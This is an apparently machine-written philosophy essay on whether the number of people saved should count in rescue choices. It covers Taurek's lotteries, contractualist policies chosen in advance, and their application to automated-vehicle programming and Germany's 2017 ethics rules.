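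A sceptic can still accept fairness and reject sums, though, because comparing two people's chances does not require adding them together.

Lang and Lawlor test their pluralism with a case in which one meteorite is heading for an island of 100,000,002 people, another is heading for an island of 100,000,001, and only one can be stopped. They think it absurd to let one additional person decide, and would toss a coin. But they would save an island of that size over Tom, who is alone in the Pacific. They would toss in the first case, as in Lawlor's choice between 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001, because counting would deprive so many people of an even chance, whereas in the second case it would deprive only Tom.

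A simple formula, which is not theirs, shows what happens when such choices repeat. Let one expected life have a value of 1, and let denying one person an even chance have a cost of *k*. Counting instead of tossing a coin between *n* people and a larger group of *m* gains (*m* − *n*)/2 and costs *kn*. The pluralist should count when

(*m* − *n*)/2 > *kn*.

Repeating a case *N* times multiplies both sides of the comparison by *N*, so the result stays the same. If *k* is 0.1, a pluralist should count when the choice is between one person and five, because 2 is greater than 0.1, and should still count over a million such cases, because 2,000,000 is greater than 100,000. The same pluralist should toss a coin when the choice is between ten people and eleven, because 0.5 is less than 1, however often that choice arises.

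Over a thousand choices between saving ten people and saving eleven, lotteries would lose 500 more lives on average than counting, while counting would deny 10,000 people an even chance. Somebody who finds those deaths unacceptable has probably given too little weight to half an expected life in the single case, and should lower *k*. They haven't discovered a reason that was missing from that case. Repetition can help a pluralist notice this kind of mistake, because 500 deaths are harder to overlook than half an expected life.

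The balance could change if one side did not grow in proportion to the number of cases. Deaths might become disproportionately bad beyond some total, for instance if they destroyed a community that could have survived fewer losses. A million small shortfalls could then together cross a threshold that none would approach alone. Lang and Lawlor discuss a related exception for catastrophes and argue that adopting it turns people who would otherwise always equalise chances into pluralists. But two million additional deaths scattered over many countries and years might not have the effects that make a catastrophe worse than its deaths taken separately.

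The value of fairness might also grow more slowly than the number of cases. If a lottery mattered mainly as a public sign that an institution respects everyone equally, the first thousand lotteries might achieve most of that, and the institution could save the greater number in later cases. But Broome and Lawlor support lotteries because each claimant is owed a chance, and lotteries held for other people don't give the claimant in case 1,001 a chance.

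Repetition could also shift the balance towards lotteries. A pluralist who gave each additional death less weight as the total rose, but gave every denied chance full weight, would have more reason to use lotteries in a million cases than in one. Greater certainty does not favour counting either. Someone who dislikes uncertainty about the number of deaths should, if anything, object less to separate tosses when there are many, because the total becomes so predictable.

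### One patient or many

People may judge a choice differently when they picture many cases, whether or not repetition gives them a reason to. In 1963, Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but was willing to take a hundred such bets. Together, the hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and about a 1 in 2,300 chance of an overall loss.

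Redelmeier and Tversky (1990) looked for a similar difference in medicine. They gave physicians and students hypothetical clinical problems about either one patient or a group of comparable patients. The two versions often led to different decisions. In one problem given to students, a woman with a blood condition could have a treatment that was beneficial on average but might harm her. Students were more likely to recommend it for one woman than for many, the opposite of what the analogy with Samuelson's bets would suggest. Whether the problem described one woman or many accounted for about 4% of the variation in the answers.

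Later studies cast doubt on the finding. DeKay and colleagues (2000) repeated the blood-condition problem with members of the general public, in a sample large enough to detect the original effect, and found no significant difference. The number of women accounted for about a third of 1% of the variation. When they improved the wording of the answers, people were slightly more likely to recommend treatment for the group. They also varied the number of patients separately from whether the risk appeared as a probability or a frequency, which the original study had changed together. Hux, Levinton and Naylor (1994) asked physicians about prescribing a drug to one patient and about recommending it in a practice guideline, which is closer to choosing a policy. They found no evidence of a difference.

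Redelmeier and Tversky (1992), however, found that physicians and students were more willing to recommend a risky treatment for one patient's chronic knee pain when they considered a series of treatments than when they considered just one. A possible explanation comes from DeKay and Kim (2005), who found that people thought it less appropriate to offset gains against losses across different patients than within one person or firm. This resembles the distinction between Parfit's recurring community and a million separate shortages, although agreement among respondents doesn't show that the distinction is morally sound.

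Even a large and reliable gap would not show which judgement was mistaken. Thinking about a group might make people notice deaths they had neglected, or make them neglect what each patient stands to lose. In the blood-condition problem, unlike in a rescue, the woman who bears the risk is also the one who may benefit. In a closer test, people would choose between tossing a coin and saving the larger group, once for a single shortage and once as a rule for a thousand shortages with different claimants each time.

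## A policy each person could accept in advance

Before a shortage arises, people don't know whether they will be alone or in a group of five, so someone could sensibly support a rule of saving the larger group, even if they later die because of it. Taurek accepts this kind of reason for saving the larger group, but he thinks it applies only in some rescues, and not in the case of the drug's owner.

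### The coastguard captain

Taurek reaches this reason through a case he expects critics to use against him. Volcanic eruptions have endangered the people of an island. Many are waiting at the north end and a handful at the southern tip, and the only coastguard ship in the area is halfway between them. Its captain, who has read Taurek's argument and believes it, tosses a coin and heads south, which amazes the crew and outrages the press.

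Taurek allows that the captain may have a duty to go straight to the north end, but he denies that this is because it would be worse for the many to die than for the few. He compares the captain with a private citizen who owns a boat. If the citizen went south because friends were there, some people might think it better to have gone north, but most would not call the choice a violation of duty. They would condemn a captain who went south for the same reason. The same number of people would die in both cases, so the numbers alone can't explain the difference.

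Taurek argues that the ship doesn't belong to the captain and that the people in danger each have an equal claim on it. The captain therefore owes them a justification that a private boat owner wouldn't owe, and personal preference isn't a sufficient one. The captain has to follow a policy that all of them could agree to.

He then imagines how they might agree. A group of people pool their money to buy a ship, and each has an equal claim on its use, even if they paid different amounts. They need a rule for emergencies in which the ship can't reach everyone, and each of them must find the rule acceptable beforehand. None of them knows whether they will be in the larger or the smaller group, so a rule of saving as many claimants as possible gives each of them the best chance of benefiting from the ship, and each can accept it for that reason alone.

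Under such a policy, the captain can explain himself to the handful in the south without telling them that their deaths are the lesser evil. They agreed to the policy along with everyone else, or, in Taurek's words, did so "theoretically, anyway". Taurek doesn't object to letting numbers matter in this way, because nobody has to concede that their own life is worth less than "two or three or three hundred others".

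The justification works only if the people at risk have equal claims on the resource and do not know where they will be when it runs short. They must also have agreed to the policy, unless it is enough that they would have agreed if asked.

The argument requires equal claims, so it doesn't cover the drug case. None of the six has a claim on the owner's drug, whereas a public hospital's supply is more like the ship. The philosopher Véronique Munoz-Dardé asks how numbers could matter to social policy if individual rescuers have no obvious duty to save more people. She gives a related answer, that our intuitions about such policies are explained by how far each of us can make a reasonable claim on others, not by the bare numbers.

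Equal claims matter less to the calculation itself. A charity that lends its ship to a poorer island may owe the people there nothing in particular. If none of them knew where they would be, a rule of saving the larger group would still give each of them the best chance of being saved, though they would lack the standing to demand the rule.

### One person's chances

Suppose a hospital is writing a rule for a single future shortage in which it can save either one person or five, and each of the six people is equally likely to be the one. Under the counting policy, which saves the five, each person has a 5/6 chance of surviving. Under the lottery policy, each person has a 1/2 chance, whichever group they are in.

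Someone might go through three such emergencies, each time with an equal chance of being any of the six. Under the counting policy, that person would survive all three with probability (5/6)³, or about 58%. Under the lottery policy, the probability would be (1/2)³, or 12.5%. Lotteries that give the smaller group less than an even chance produce probabilities between these two.

| Policy for one against five | Chance of surviving one emergency | Chance of surviving three |
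|---|---|---|
| Counting | 83% | 58% |
| 10% guarantee for the smaller group | 77% | 45% |
| Weighted lottery | 72% | 38% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 12.5% |

With the weighted lottery, for example, a person survives if they are one of the five and the five win (a probability of 5/6 × 5/6), or if they are alone and win (1/6 × 1/6). Their total chance of survival is 26/36, or about 72%.

No procedure could give all six people more than a 5/6 chance of survival, because the drug can save at most five of them. If the hospital adopts the counting policy before anyone knows their place, each person has that 5/6 chance, compared with 1/2 under the coin. This removes much of the contractualist case for the coin. A defender of lotteries can answer that chances should be equal at the moment of rescue, when people's places are known. But they then have to explain why equality at that moment is worth lowering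 everyone's earlier chance of survival from 5/6 to 1/2.

Counting already has the advantage when the rule will apply only once. Over three emergencies, the advantage grows from 1.7 times the chance of survival to 4.6 times. So if anything here should move a numbers sceptic, it is that the rule is chosen in advance, not that it covers many cases. A hospital can use the argument when it writes a rule for one shortage next month, but not when it decides a million shortages one at a time, without a standing rule and always after the patients have arrived.

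Most people who live under such a policy will never be in a shortage. Suppose that one person in a thousand will be, and that every shortage forces a choice between saving one person and saving five. Each person's chance of dying in a shortage is then 1 in 2,000 under the lottery policy and 1 in 6,000 under the counting policy, so the counting policy gives everyone a small benefit. In the milder mix of cases, where most groups were equal, the counting policy raises a random claimant's chance of survival only from 50% to about 53%, since 1,130,000 of the 2,130,000 claimants survive.

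The same reasoning can apply when the number of deaths is uncertain. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) describes a choice between saving a hundred Texans from certain death and removing a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die. Protecting New York prevents 800 deaths on average, though it will almost certainly prevent none. Francis credits Michael Otsuka with suggesting that someone who rejects aggregation might still defend a social policy of saving the greater expected number, because it would be in each person's interests ex ante.

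The figures support Otsuka. Someone equally likely to be any of these people would face a risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 under a policy of saving the Texans, and about 1 in 80,000 under a policy of protecting New York. In Francis's case, though, the rescuer knows everyone by name, so the defence would have to rest on a policy the government chose before anyone knew who the hundred would be.

### When counting raises a person's chance

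People needn't be equally likely to occupy every place for the argument to work. Suppose that a fraction *u* of the shortages a person might be in have unequal groups, and that in those shortages the person has a probability *q* of being in the larger group. Under the lottery policy, the person's chance of survival is ½. Under the counting policy, it is

(1 − *u*)/2 + *uq*,

which is higher than ½ by

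*u*(*q* − ½).

Counting therefore raises a person's chance only if that person is more likely than not to be in the larger group when the groups are unequal. In the milder mix, about 15% of claimants are in unequal cases, and about 70% of those are in the larger group, which gives the three-point gain.

Saving the larger group instead of tossing a coin raises the chance of rescue by ten percentage points for someone with a 60% chance of being among the five, but lowers it by ten for someone with a 40% chance, as may be true of people who live where they have few neighbours. The threshold is also one half for other lotteries. If the smaller group wins with probability *p*, someone with probability *q* of being in the larger group has a *q* − *p*(2*q* − 1) chance of rescue when the groups are unequal, which is below *q* whenever *q* is above one half.

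A claimant picked at random always passes this test, because when two groups are unequal, the larger one contains more than half of the people. A claimant can fail it only if they know something about where they will be.

The islanders might get the probabilities from records of past eruptions and of where people were at the time. Philosophers who imagine a social contract often have no such records and stipulate the probabilities instead. One assumption, associated with the economist John Harsanyi, is that parties to the contract should reason as if each had an equal chance of being anyone. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues against a version of this assumption that the philosopher Lara Buchak relies on, calling it untenable.

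The captain's policy doesn't need the stipulation if the islanders have real evidence, which doesn't have to be precise because any probability above one half is enough. But if an islander had no idea where they would be and refused to treat that ignorance as a probability, the calculation would give them no reason to prefer counting.

People also disagree about how cautious the parties to such a contract should be. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice in an "original position", where they don't know their own talents, tastes and ambitions. Dworkin, in *The Original Position*, mentions critics who thought that only people of conservative temperament would choose Rawls's principles, and that natural gamblers would not. Temperament makes little difference to the choice of a rescue policy, because each claimant either lives or dies. A gambler and a cautious person both do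 best with the higher chance of living. For someone who looks only at the worst possible result, that result is death under either policy.

### Counting without adding up

Each percentage for a random claimant is the average number of survivors divided by the number of claimants. The policy that saves the most people therefore always gives a random claimant the best chance, so a critic might suspect that the sceptic is still adding up lives and presenting the total as an individual's chance.

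The arithmetic is the same, but the sceptic uses it differently. A traveller might look up how many passengers each airline has killed per million carried, and book with the safest. The traveller uses other people's deaths as evidence of their own risk. They don't have to think that the deaths add up to a loss that is bad for anyone, or even care about the other passengers. Each islander likewise uses the sizes of the two groups to estimate and compare their own chance of being rescued under each policy. No islander's gain has to outweigh another's loss, because nobody's chance goes down when they choose the policy.

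Aggregation usually worries philosophers because it seems to let a group override a person. *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* connects Rawls's, Thomas Nagel's and Scanlon's resistance to aggregation with their shared view that we should justify ethical principles to individuals one by one. The captain's policy passes that test at the time the islanders adopt it.

*Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang 2024) helps to show how much a sceptic concedes by accepting such a policy. It distinguishes between numbers used in *justification*, as reasons for accepting or rejecting a rule, and numbers used in *adjudication*, as something that rescuers following the rule must consider when they decide whom to save. Zhang thinks that someone can keep sums out of the justification of a rule and still allow numbers in its content. People may have strong personal reasons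 to want a rule that requires rescuers to count the people they could save.

The policy depends on numbers, since the captain has to find out which end of the island has more people, but each islander's own chance of survival is what justifies it.

The claim that choosing a policy forces a numbers sceptic to count may concern only what the sceptic must write into the policy. Read that way, it is true if the sceptic judges policies by each person's prospects and everyone meets the condition on *q*, because everybody then has a personal reason to reject the lottery policy and nobody has a personal reason to keep it. A sceptic who instead compares what people actually lose once the emergency has come can still reject the claim, because a single person left to die under the counting policy would have had an even chance of being saved under the lottery policy.

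A numbers sceptic can accept the policy without regarding three million deaths as worse than one million, just as the traveller can choose an airline without taking a view about the total badness of plane crashes. Accepting the policy also doesn't commit the sceptic to thinking that the owner of the drug, who is bound by no policy, must give it to the five. The sceptic denies only that group size is a reason *in itself*, and here group size matters because of what the rule does for each person who lives under it.

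A sceptic and an aggregationist might write the same policy for the island for different reasons. If some islanders learned that they would usually be in the smaller group, the sceptic's reason would no longer apply to them, but the aggregationist's reason would be unaffected.

### Zhang's argument from equal consideration

Zhang has a separate argument for saving the larger group that doesn't depend on anyone being ignorant of their place. It applies to a rescuer who can see exactly who is in danger, with A on one side and B and C on the other.

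According to Zhang, a rescuer who saves A treats A's life as important enough to justify forgoing the value of saving two other people. B's life is just as important as A's, so it must also be worth forgoing that much. But saving B, together with C, means forgoing only the value of saving one person. The reason to save B when that means losing one life must therefore be stronger than the reason to save A when that means losing two. A rescuer who saves A anyway has given B's life less consideration than A's.

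B can make this complaint on B's own behalf, without speaking for C or the pair, so Zhang thinks a contractualist can accept it. The complaint gets stronger as B's group gets larger. If B is one of a million, the rescuer has treated A's life as worth forgoing a million others, and B's life as no stronger a reason to forgo one person than A's life is to forgo the million. Zhang contrasts this with Scanlon's earlier tie-breaking argument, in which each member of the larger group has an equally strong complaint whether the group contains two people or a billion.

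The argument is meant to rule out lotteries too. Zhang objects that a fair coin ignores that the reasons on one side are stronger. A weighted lottery reflects this difference, but Zhang thinks we should simply do what we have stronger reason to do. Nobody would hold a lottery, even a weighted one, to decide between saving one person's life and saving another person's arm.

All this assumes that saving two people has more value than saving one. Zhang admits to using aggregate value indirectly. Zhang also distinguishes the contractualist view that sums of well-being cannot justify acts from the further view, which Zhang attributes to Taurek, that no such sums exist. Taurek can therefore reject the first step. In his view, a rescuer who saves A lets B die and lets C die, but doesn't forgo a larger combined value.

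The captain's reasoning is harder for Taurek to reject than Zhang's because it contains no premise about aggregate value. But it covers fewer cases, since it applies only to policies that people adopt before they know what position they will be in. Zhang's argument covers the doctor at the bedside, provided the doctor already believes two deaths are worse than one.

### From an interest in a rule to a claim to rescue

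Contractualists have a particular reason to want to connect the advance choice to the rescue itself. R. Jay Wallace's *The Moral Nexus* (2019) presents interpersonal morality as a set of requirements that each agent owes to other individuals, who have a claim to the agent's compliance. On this view, if the rescuer has a duty to save the five, the rescuer must owe it to particular people. Wallace nevertheless argues that contractualism can include a duty to save the greater number.

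The islanders' calculation suggests how such an argument could work. Before an emergency, each person has an interest in a principle that requires rescuers to save the larger group, because it gives that person the best chance of being rescued. Nobody has a comparable interest in a principle that permits rescuers to save the smaller group or toss a coin, so each person can reasonably reject those principles. The remaining principle gives every member of the larger group a claim to rescue in an emergency. That claim depends on which group is larger, but each person wants the principle because it improves their own chance of rescue, not because it saves more people.

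Fischer examines Wallace's argument in *Counting People and Making People Count* (2020) and concludes that it doesn't reconcile contractualism with a duty to save the greater number. Fischer also doubts that common sense supports the duty as firmly as it seems to, and describes two everyday cases in which it seems permissible to save either the smaller or the greater number. Fischer argues that this permission fits our other judgements about value.

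A difficult step in any contractualist argument from people's prospects is getting from an earlier interest in a principle to a claim at the time of rescue. Last week, the lone swimmer had an interest in a rule of saving the larger group, but that interest is gone by the time the lifeguard arrives. The contractualist has to explain why last week's interest settles what the lifeguard owes the swimmer today. One possible answer is that everyone has to live under some general principle and so should assess it in general terms, but a critic can ask why that assessment must leave out the position of someone for whom the principle will be fatal.

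Fischer's everyday cases are a bigger problem for Wallace's conclusion than for the captain's duty. If the cases are convincing, they show that a rescuer may sometimes save fewer people, as Taurek thinks the owner of the drug may. But a captain in charge of a shared ship could still have a duty to follow the policy its owners adopted.

### Agreements that nobody made

If the islanders voted for the counting policy when they bought the ship, they actually consented to it, even though the eruption was still hypothetical. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, compares this kind of consent to agreeing to drive a friend to the airport if the friend's car is still in the repair shop. People can also consent tacitly, for example by accepting the benefits of an arrangement in a context where this counts as a sign of agreement. But most patients have never voted on how a hospital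 should use a scarce drug, and few could say what its rule is. In their case Taurek has to rely on hypothetical agreement, which he allows for with the words "theoretically, anyway."

Dworkin argues that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", so it doesn't give us the reason an actual contract does to hold people to its terms even if they misjudged their own interests when they signed. He imagines a poker game in which the players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One player wants to throw the hand in. Another, who is about to win, refuses, and the first replies that the second would have agreed to this solution before the game. Dworkin thinks this reply only points out that the solution is fair. If the second player could show that it wasn't fair, the hypothetical agreement would add nothing to the case for it.

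Someone's willingness to accept a deal in advance is sometimes no evidence that enforcing it later is fair. Suppose the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to force the owner to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. The islanders at the southern tip seem to be in the same position. They would have accepted the counting policy last year, but they now know something that makes it very bad for them.

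Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent can help to justify a doctor in giving a transfusion to an unconscious, bleeding man who would agree to it if he were awake. But this man's will is already inclined towards the transfusion in his actual circumstances, whereas the southerners would refuse if the captain asked them during the eruption.

The fact that a policy was in everyone's interest does not by itself make it fair to apply. Dworkin distinguishes two senses of "interest". A bet can be in someone's *antecedent* interest because it offers the best odds, and still be against their *actual* interest because the horse loses. Someone holding a ticket on a long shot might do well to sell it before the race for twice the price, but that doesn't make it fair to take the ticket for the same sum when the horse is about to win.

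This example applies to a captain who has always used lotteries. Each person in the south then holds something like a ticket, worth an even chance of rescue. If the captain drops the lottery on the day of the eruption, arguing that everyone would once have preferred counting, the southerners lose the ticket and get nothing for it. If the counting policy had been in force for years, they would have had years of lower risk in return. Dworkin's examples of the painting and the ticket are therefore a stronger objection to a captain who improvises than to one who follows a standing policy. Even so, receiving that benefit doesn't mean the southerners agreed to give up an even chance of rescue, and they can still ask whether the policy was fair.

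Stark replies that Dworkin's objection doesn't apply to moral theories that use hypothetical consent to justify principles. Most moral duties, such as the duty not to harm people unnecessarily, bind people whether or not they have consented to them. A contractualist asks what people would accept in order to identify moral principles, not to find a substitute for a promise, so it doesn't matter that only real promises bind as promises.

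Stark's reply suits the captain's case quite well, because the question is whether the captain wrongs the southerners by sailing north. A principle could settle that even if they had never heard of it, since nobody is asking them to keep their word or obey an order.

The argument then depends on whether the imagined choice is set up properly. Stark explains that contract theorists idealise the people who choose to remove irrelevant influences on their decision. Someone who favours counting will say that an islander's knowledge of being in the south is such an influence, like the poker player's knowledge of a winning hand. A defender of lotteries will say that being in the south is what makes this islander's claim urgent, so knowing it is not a bias. Asking what the islanders would agree to in ignorance can't resolve that disagreement, because the two sides disagree about whether the islanders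 should choose in ignorance.

David Estlund has proposed a way that people could be bound by an authority they never agreed to. He points out in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* that we have some moral obligations without choosing them, such as the requirement to help someone in need. He extends this idea to authority in *Normative consent and authority*, arguing that if it is wrong for someone to refuse consent, the refusal is void and the person is under the authority anyway. He argues that the same holds for someone who never had the chance to refuse, if refusing would have been wrong.

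Estlund writes about the duty to obey, so the idea needs some adapting to fit a rescue. An islander who knew nothing about where they would be and vetoed the counting policy would lower everyone's chance of survival, including their own, which would plausibly be wrong. It is much less plausible that someone who expected to be in the south would act wrongly by insisting on a lottery. Both judgements depend on how the policy treats the person who might refuse, which is the independent reason that Dworkin told contract theorists to look for.

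The captain's reason would be that the policy gave each person with an equal claim the best chance available when somebody had to set a rule. Regulators of automated vehicles have reasoned in a similar way about software that manufacturers write before any accident. A doctor who has one dose of the drug, six patients already on the ward and no rule to follow can't give that reason, whatever the patients would have said a year earlier.

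## Automated vehicles and AI models: rules fixed before the cases arise

Suppose a driverless boat replaces the lifeguard who had time to reach only one of two rocks, with five swimmers on one and a single swimmer on the other. An engineer wrote the boat's rule for such cases two years ago, and the manufacturer installed it in ten thousand boats. Although this boat is dealing with a single case, the engineer's choice of rule determined what all ten thousand would do in cases like it.

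The engineer and the boat also have different information. The boat's cameras may show how many people are on each rock, and perhaps that one is a child, but the boat has no information about the other boats' rescues. The engineer couldn't know who would be on which rock, but could estimate from coastguard records how often the groups would be unequal. The engineer is in much the same position as the islanders who chose a policy before the eruption, and the boat is in the position of the captain during it.

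Many automated decisions amount to one choice when a single act settles them all and the person who performs it can foresee the pattern. An engineer who installs a coin-tossing program in ten thousand boats makes one choice, even though each boat then holds its own lottery, whereas ten thousand lifeguards who each decide to toss a coin make ten thousand. The engineer also makes a choice by writing no rule for unequal groups, because the boats will still go to one rock or the other.

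The choice is rarely final, since manufacturers can update their software. If the fleet meets ten such emergencies a year and the manufacturer reconsiders the rule every month, each decision covers less than one rescue on average. The manufacturer then can't predict the total outcome of any one decision with the near-certainty that a million coin tosses would allow.

Developers also have options that a running system lacks. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, describes the novelist Dorothy Allison's response to a dilemma about a lifeboat that could go either to five people or to one. Allison refused to choose and thought the only proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. That question doesn't help a rescuer already at sea, but it is a good one for developers, who can still try to prevent such dilemmas when they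 design a system.

Philosophers have mostly discussed these issues using cars. Nyholm notes that Frances Kamm, who devised the speeding-ambulance example, imagined a preprogrammed, self-driving ambulance as early as 1996. Cars differ from rescue boats in that all six swimmers will drown without help, whereas a pedestrian on the pavement is safe unless the car swerves. So someone who would send the boat to the five might still refuse to let a car kill one person to spare five.

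### Small risks across a whole fleet

When the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich worked with automotive engineers at Stanford, the group spent its meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk. He had expected to discuss whether a car should sacrifice its passengers or pedestrians. In The Conversation, he explains that the crosswalk question is a serious ethical one. "Algorithms become policy," he writes, because engineers determine how every car with their software will drive, while a human driver's habits affect only one car.

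Suppose that 50 million people each approach 200 crosswalks a year in automated cars, and that slowing down adds two seconds to each approach and prevents one death per 100 million approaches. The benefit in any one approach is negligible, but over a year, slowing down prevents 100 deaths and takes up about 630 years of people's time.

Someone who aggregates would compare those two totals. A numbers sceptic can judge the policy without the totals if the people who ride in the cars also cross the roads on foot. Each person loses just under seven minutes a year, and their chance of being killed falls by an average of 1 in 500,000. Each can ask whether that is a good exchange for themselves, as the members of Parfit's community could.

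Engineers can't avoid the choice by training cars to imitate human drivers. Himmelreich cites research in Portland which found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians as white pedestrians before they could cross, and that black pedestrians waited a third longer. A manufacturer that copied those habits would apply them at every crosswalk.

Even a car's position within its lane can change who dies. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, describe an automated car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Moving away from the truck makes the passengers safer but puts the cyclist at greater risk. On any one journey, probably nothing happens. Over millions of miles, the position that the engineers chose affects how many passengers and how many cyclists die. Awad and colleagues call this the statistical trolley problem, after the well-known dilemma about diverting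 a runaway trolley from five people towards one. They give an example with two programs, both much safer than human drivers:

| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Programs A and B each kill 20 people, so counting deaths can't settle the choice between them. But A reduces passenger deaths by 81% and cyclist deaths by 75%, while B reduces passenger deaths by 99% and cyclist deaths by 5%. A cyclist has an obvious objection to B, even though its programmers didn't select any particular cyclist to kill.

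*The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) pairs the trolley problem with the bull bar, a metal frame on the front of a vehicle that protects it in a collision but can make a pedestrian's injuries worse. A driver who fits one isn't deciding to hurt anyone in particular, and after a fatal crash it may be impossible to tell whether the pedestrian would have lived without it. But a regulator with records of thousands of crashes may be able to tell that bull bars lead to more deaths, and can ban them. Similarly, the effect of software that keeps a car slightly closer to cyclists may show up only in the statistics.

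### Judging a crash and judging a design

Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that it is a mistake to work out the right response to each kind of crash and then program the car to follow it, partly because of how engineers build these cars. In machine learning, programmers provide examples of situations and desirable responses rather than writing out every response by hand, and a learning algorithm generates a program from the examples. Adding examples of one situation can therefore change how the car behaves in others.

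Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers arguing about how many of a car's training examples should involve unavoidable crashes. One wants to leave such crashes out because they are very rare. The other thinks it is extremely important for the car to do the right thing when they happen. The first replies that training for crashes could make the car worse at ordinary driving, or even cause it to crash more often.

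If this is right, two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible could agree on a car that sometimes hits five people instead of one. Suppose that a fleet trained on crash examples has 1,000 crashes a year in which it must hit either one person or five, and that it always hits the one. Another fleet, trained only to avoid dangerous situations, has 300 such crashes a year and hits the five in half of them. The first fleet kills 1,000 people a year and the second kills about 900. The second fleet kills fewer people as long as it has fewer than 333 of these crashes a year. With fewer than 200, it would kill fewer even if it hit the five every time.

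The second fleet's designers chose its design by counting deaths, although its crashes might look like the result of a lottery policy. An aggregationist who designs cars therefore doesn't always have a reason to install the counting policy, and we can infer little about designers' views from a car whose choices don't seem to depend on the number of people at risk.

Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that engineers should program cars not to swerve around a person in their path if swerving would endanger other people, even if we think a bystander should divert a trolley from five people towards one.

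The engineer Chris Gerdes takes a similar view in an example from Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025), in which a cyclist illegally rides through a stop sign. He argues that an automated car would be justified in hitting the cyclist if the alternative were to swerve into the opposite lane and strike a car with five people inside. He asks why anyone would choose to harm someone "who is not part of the dilemma at hand". Hitting the cyclist would also harm fewer people, but Gerdes's reason would apply equally if five cyclists had ridden through the sign and the oncoming car held one person.

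Fault is one of the main differences between road crashes and Taurek's case. According to Nyholm, both Kamm and Antti Kauppinen think that people who cause a dangerous situation may be liable to bear more of the risk. None of the six people who need the drug caused the shortage, so a fault-based rule that makes sense for crashes may be irrelevant to their case.

### What single cases can still teach

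Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends the use of simple cases. One objection is that they will never happen. Himmelreich argued that a car moving slowly enough to control whom it hits could probably avoid the collision, while a car moving too fast to avoid it would probably lack that control. Keeling points to plausible exceptions, such as a bus that swerves into a car's lane on a bridge, but thinks the objection fails even without them, because cases that never happen can still be useful. The ideal gas law, for example, helps physicists understand real gases even though ideal gases don't exist.

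Keeling uses simple cases to find out which features of an action matter. Engineers can learn from these cases even if they don't expect them to happen. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. An automated car can brake, and the pedestrians will die, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the motorcyclist but saving the crowd. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to hit the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, so something else must matter too, such as the difference between killing people and letting them die.

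Keeling also distinguishes a *criterion of rightness*, which explains what makes an action right, from a *decision procedure*, which is a method for choosing what to do. Simple cases may help with the criterion even if no engineer should turn them into instructions. Basl and Behrends largely agree. They allow that a trolley case might support a principle of saving as many lives as possible, and object only to programming the verdict into the car.

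Another objection is that real crashes involve risk, whereas the outcomes in the simple cases are certain. Keeling replies that we need to know how good or bad each outcome is before we can weigh outcomes by their probabilities. That seems right, but it helps less with the question of whether numbers count. If the result of each action is certain, each person's chance of survival is either zero or one, and a complaint about someone's chances is equivalent to a complaint about what happens to them. The two complaints differ only when there is some risk, so a case with certain results can't show which one matters.

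A rule that Keeling attributes to Derek Leben makes the problem clear. For each action, the car calculates each person's chance of survival. It then picks the action for which the lowest of these chances is highest. The rule is anti-aggregative because it compares actions by the worst-placed person's chance of survival and never adds up deaths.

Suppose a car must hit either five people, who would each have a 10% chance of surviving, or one person, who would have a 5% chance. Everyone it misses is safe. Under Leben's rule, the car hits the five, because a 10% chance of survival is better than 5%. This kills 4.5 people on average, while hitting the one person would kill 0.95, so over a thousand such crashes the rule leads to 3,550 more expected deaths.

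But the developer can apply the same rule before anyone knows who will be where. If each of the six people is equally likely to be in any of the six places, everybody has a 25% chance of surviving if the car hits the five and an 84% chance if it hits the one. Under Leben's rule, the developer should then program the car to hit the one.

The two calculations give opposite answers because the car's uses people's chances once they are in its path, while the developer's uses their chances beforehand. A sceptic who designs cars must decide which chances matter, and that choice affects far more lives than any single crash.

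Keeling's practical objection to putting such a rule in the car is that the car may not be able to tell how many people are in danger, let alone how likely each is to survive. The developer also has to rely on estimates, but can base them on many past crashes.

### Germany's rule on reducing injuries

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car executives and a bishop. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty rules. Rule 9 bans any distinction between potential victims based on age, sex or physical or mental condition. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but adds that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."

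The last two parts seem to conflict, because a car programmed to injure as few people as possible will sometimes hit one person to avoid five, which looks like offsetting. The Commission tries to reconcile them by appealing to what people know when the developer writes the program.

The Commission begins with a 2006 judgment by Germany's constitutional court on the Aviation Security Act, which had allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked plane. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would treat them as mere instruments. The Commission considers programming a car different because nobody yet knows who the victims will be. Minimising their number could be justified if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". The program would then have served the interests of everyone, including the people it later killed.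 The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but lowers the risk for everyone.

This is close to Taurek's explanation of the coastguard captain's policy, though the Commission doesn't require the road users to have agreed to anything. The TUM interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* draws the same contrast between a plane full of people we can identify and general programming to reduce casualties. It adds that the severity of injuries matters as well as their number, so a car shouldn't kill one person to avoid grazing several.

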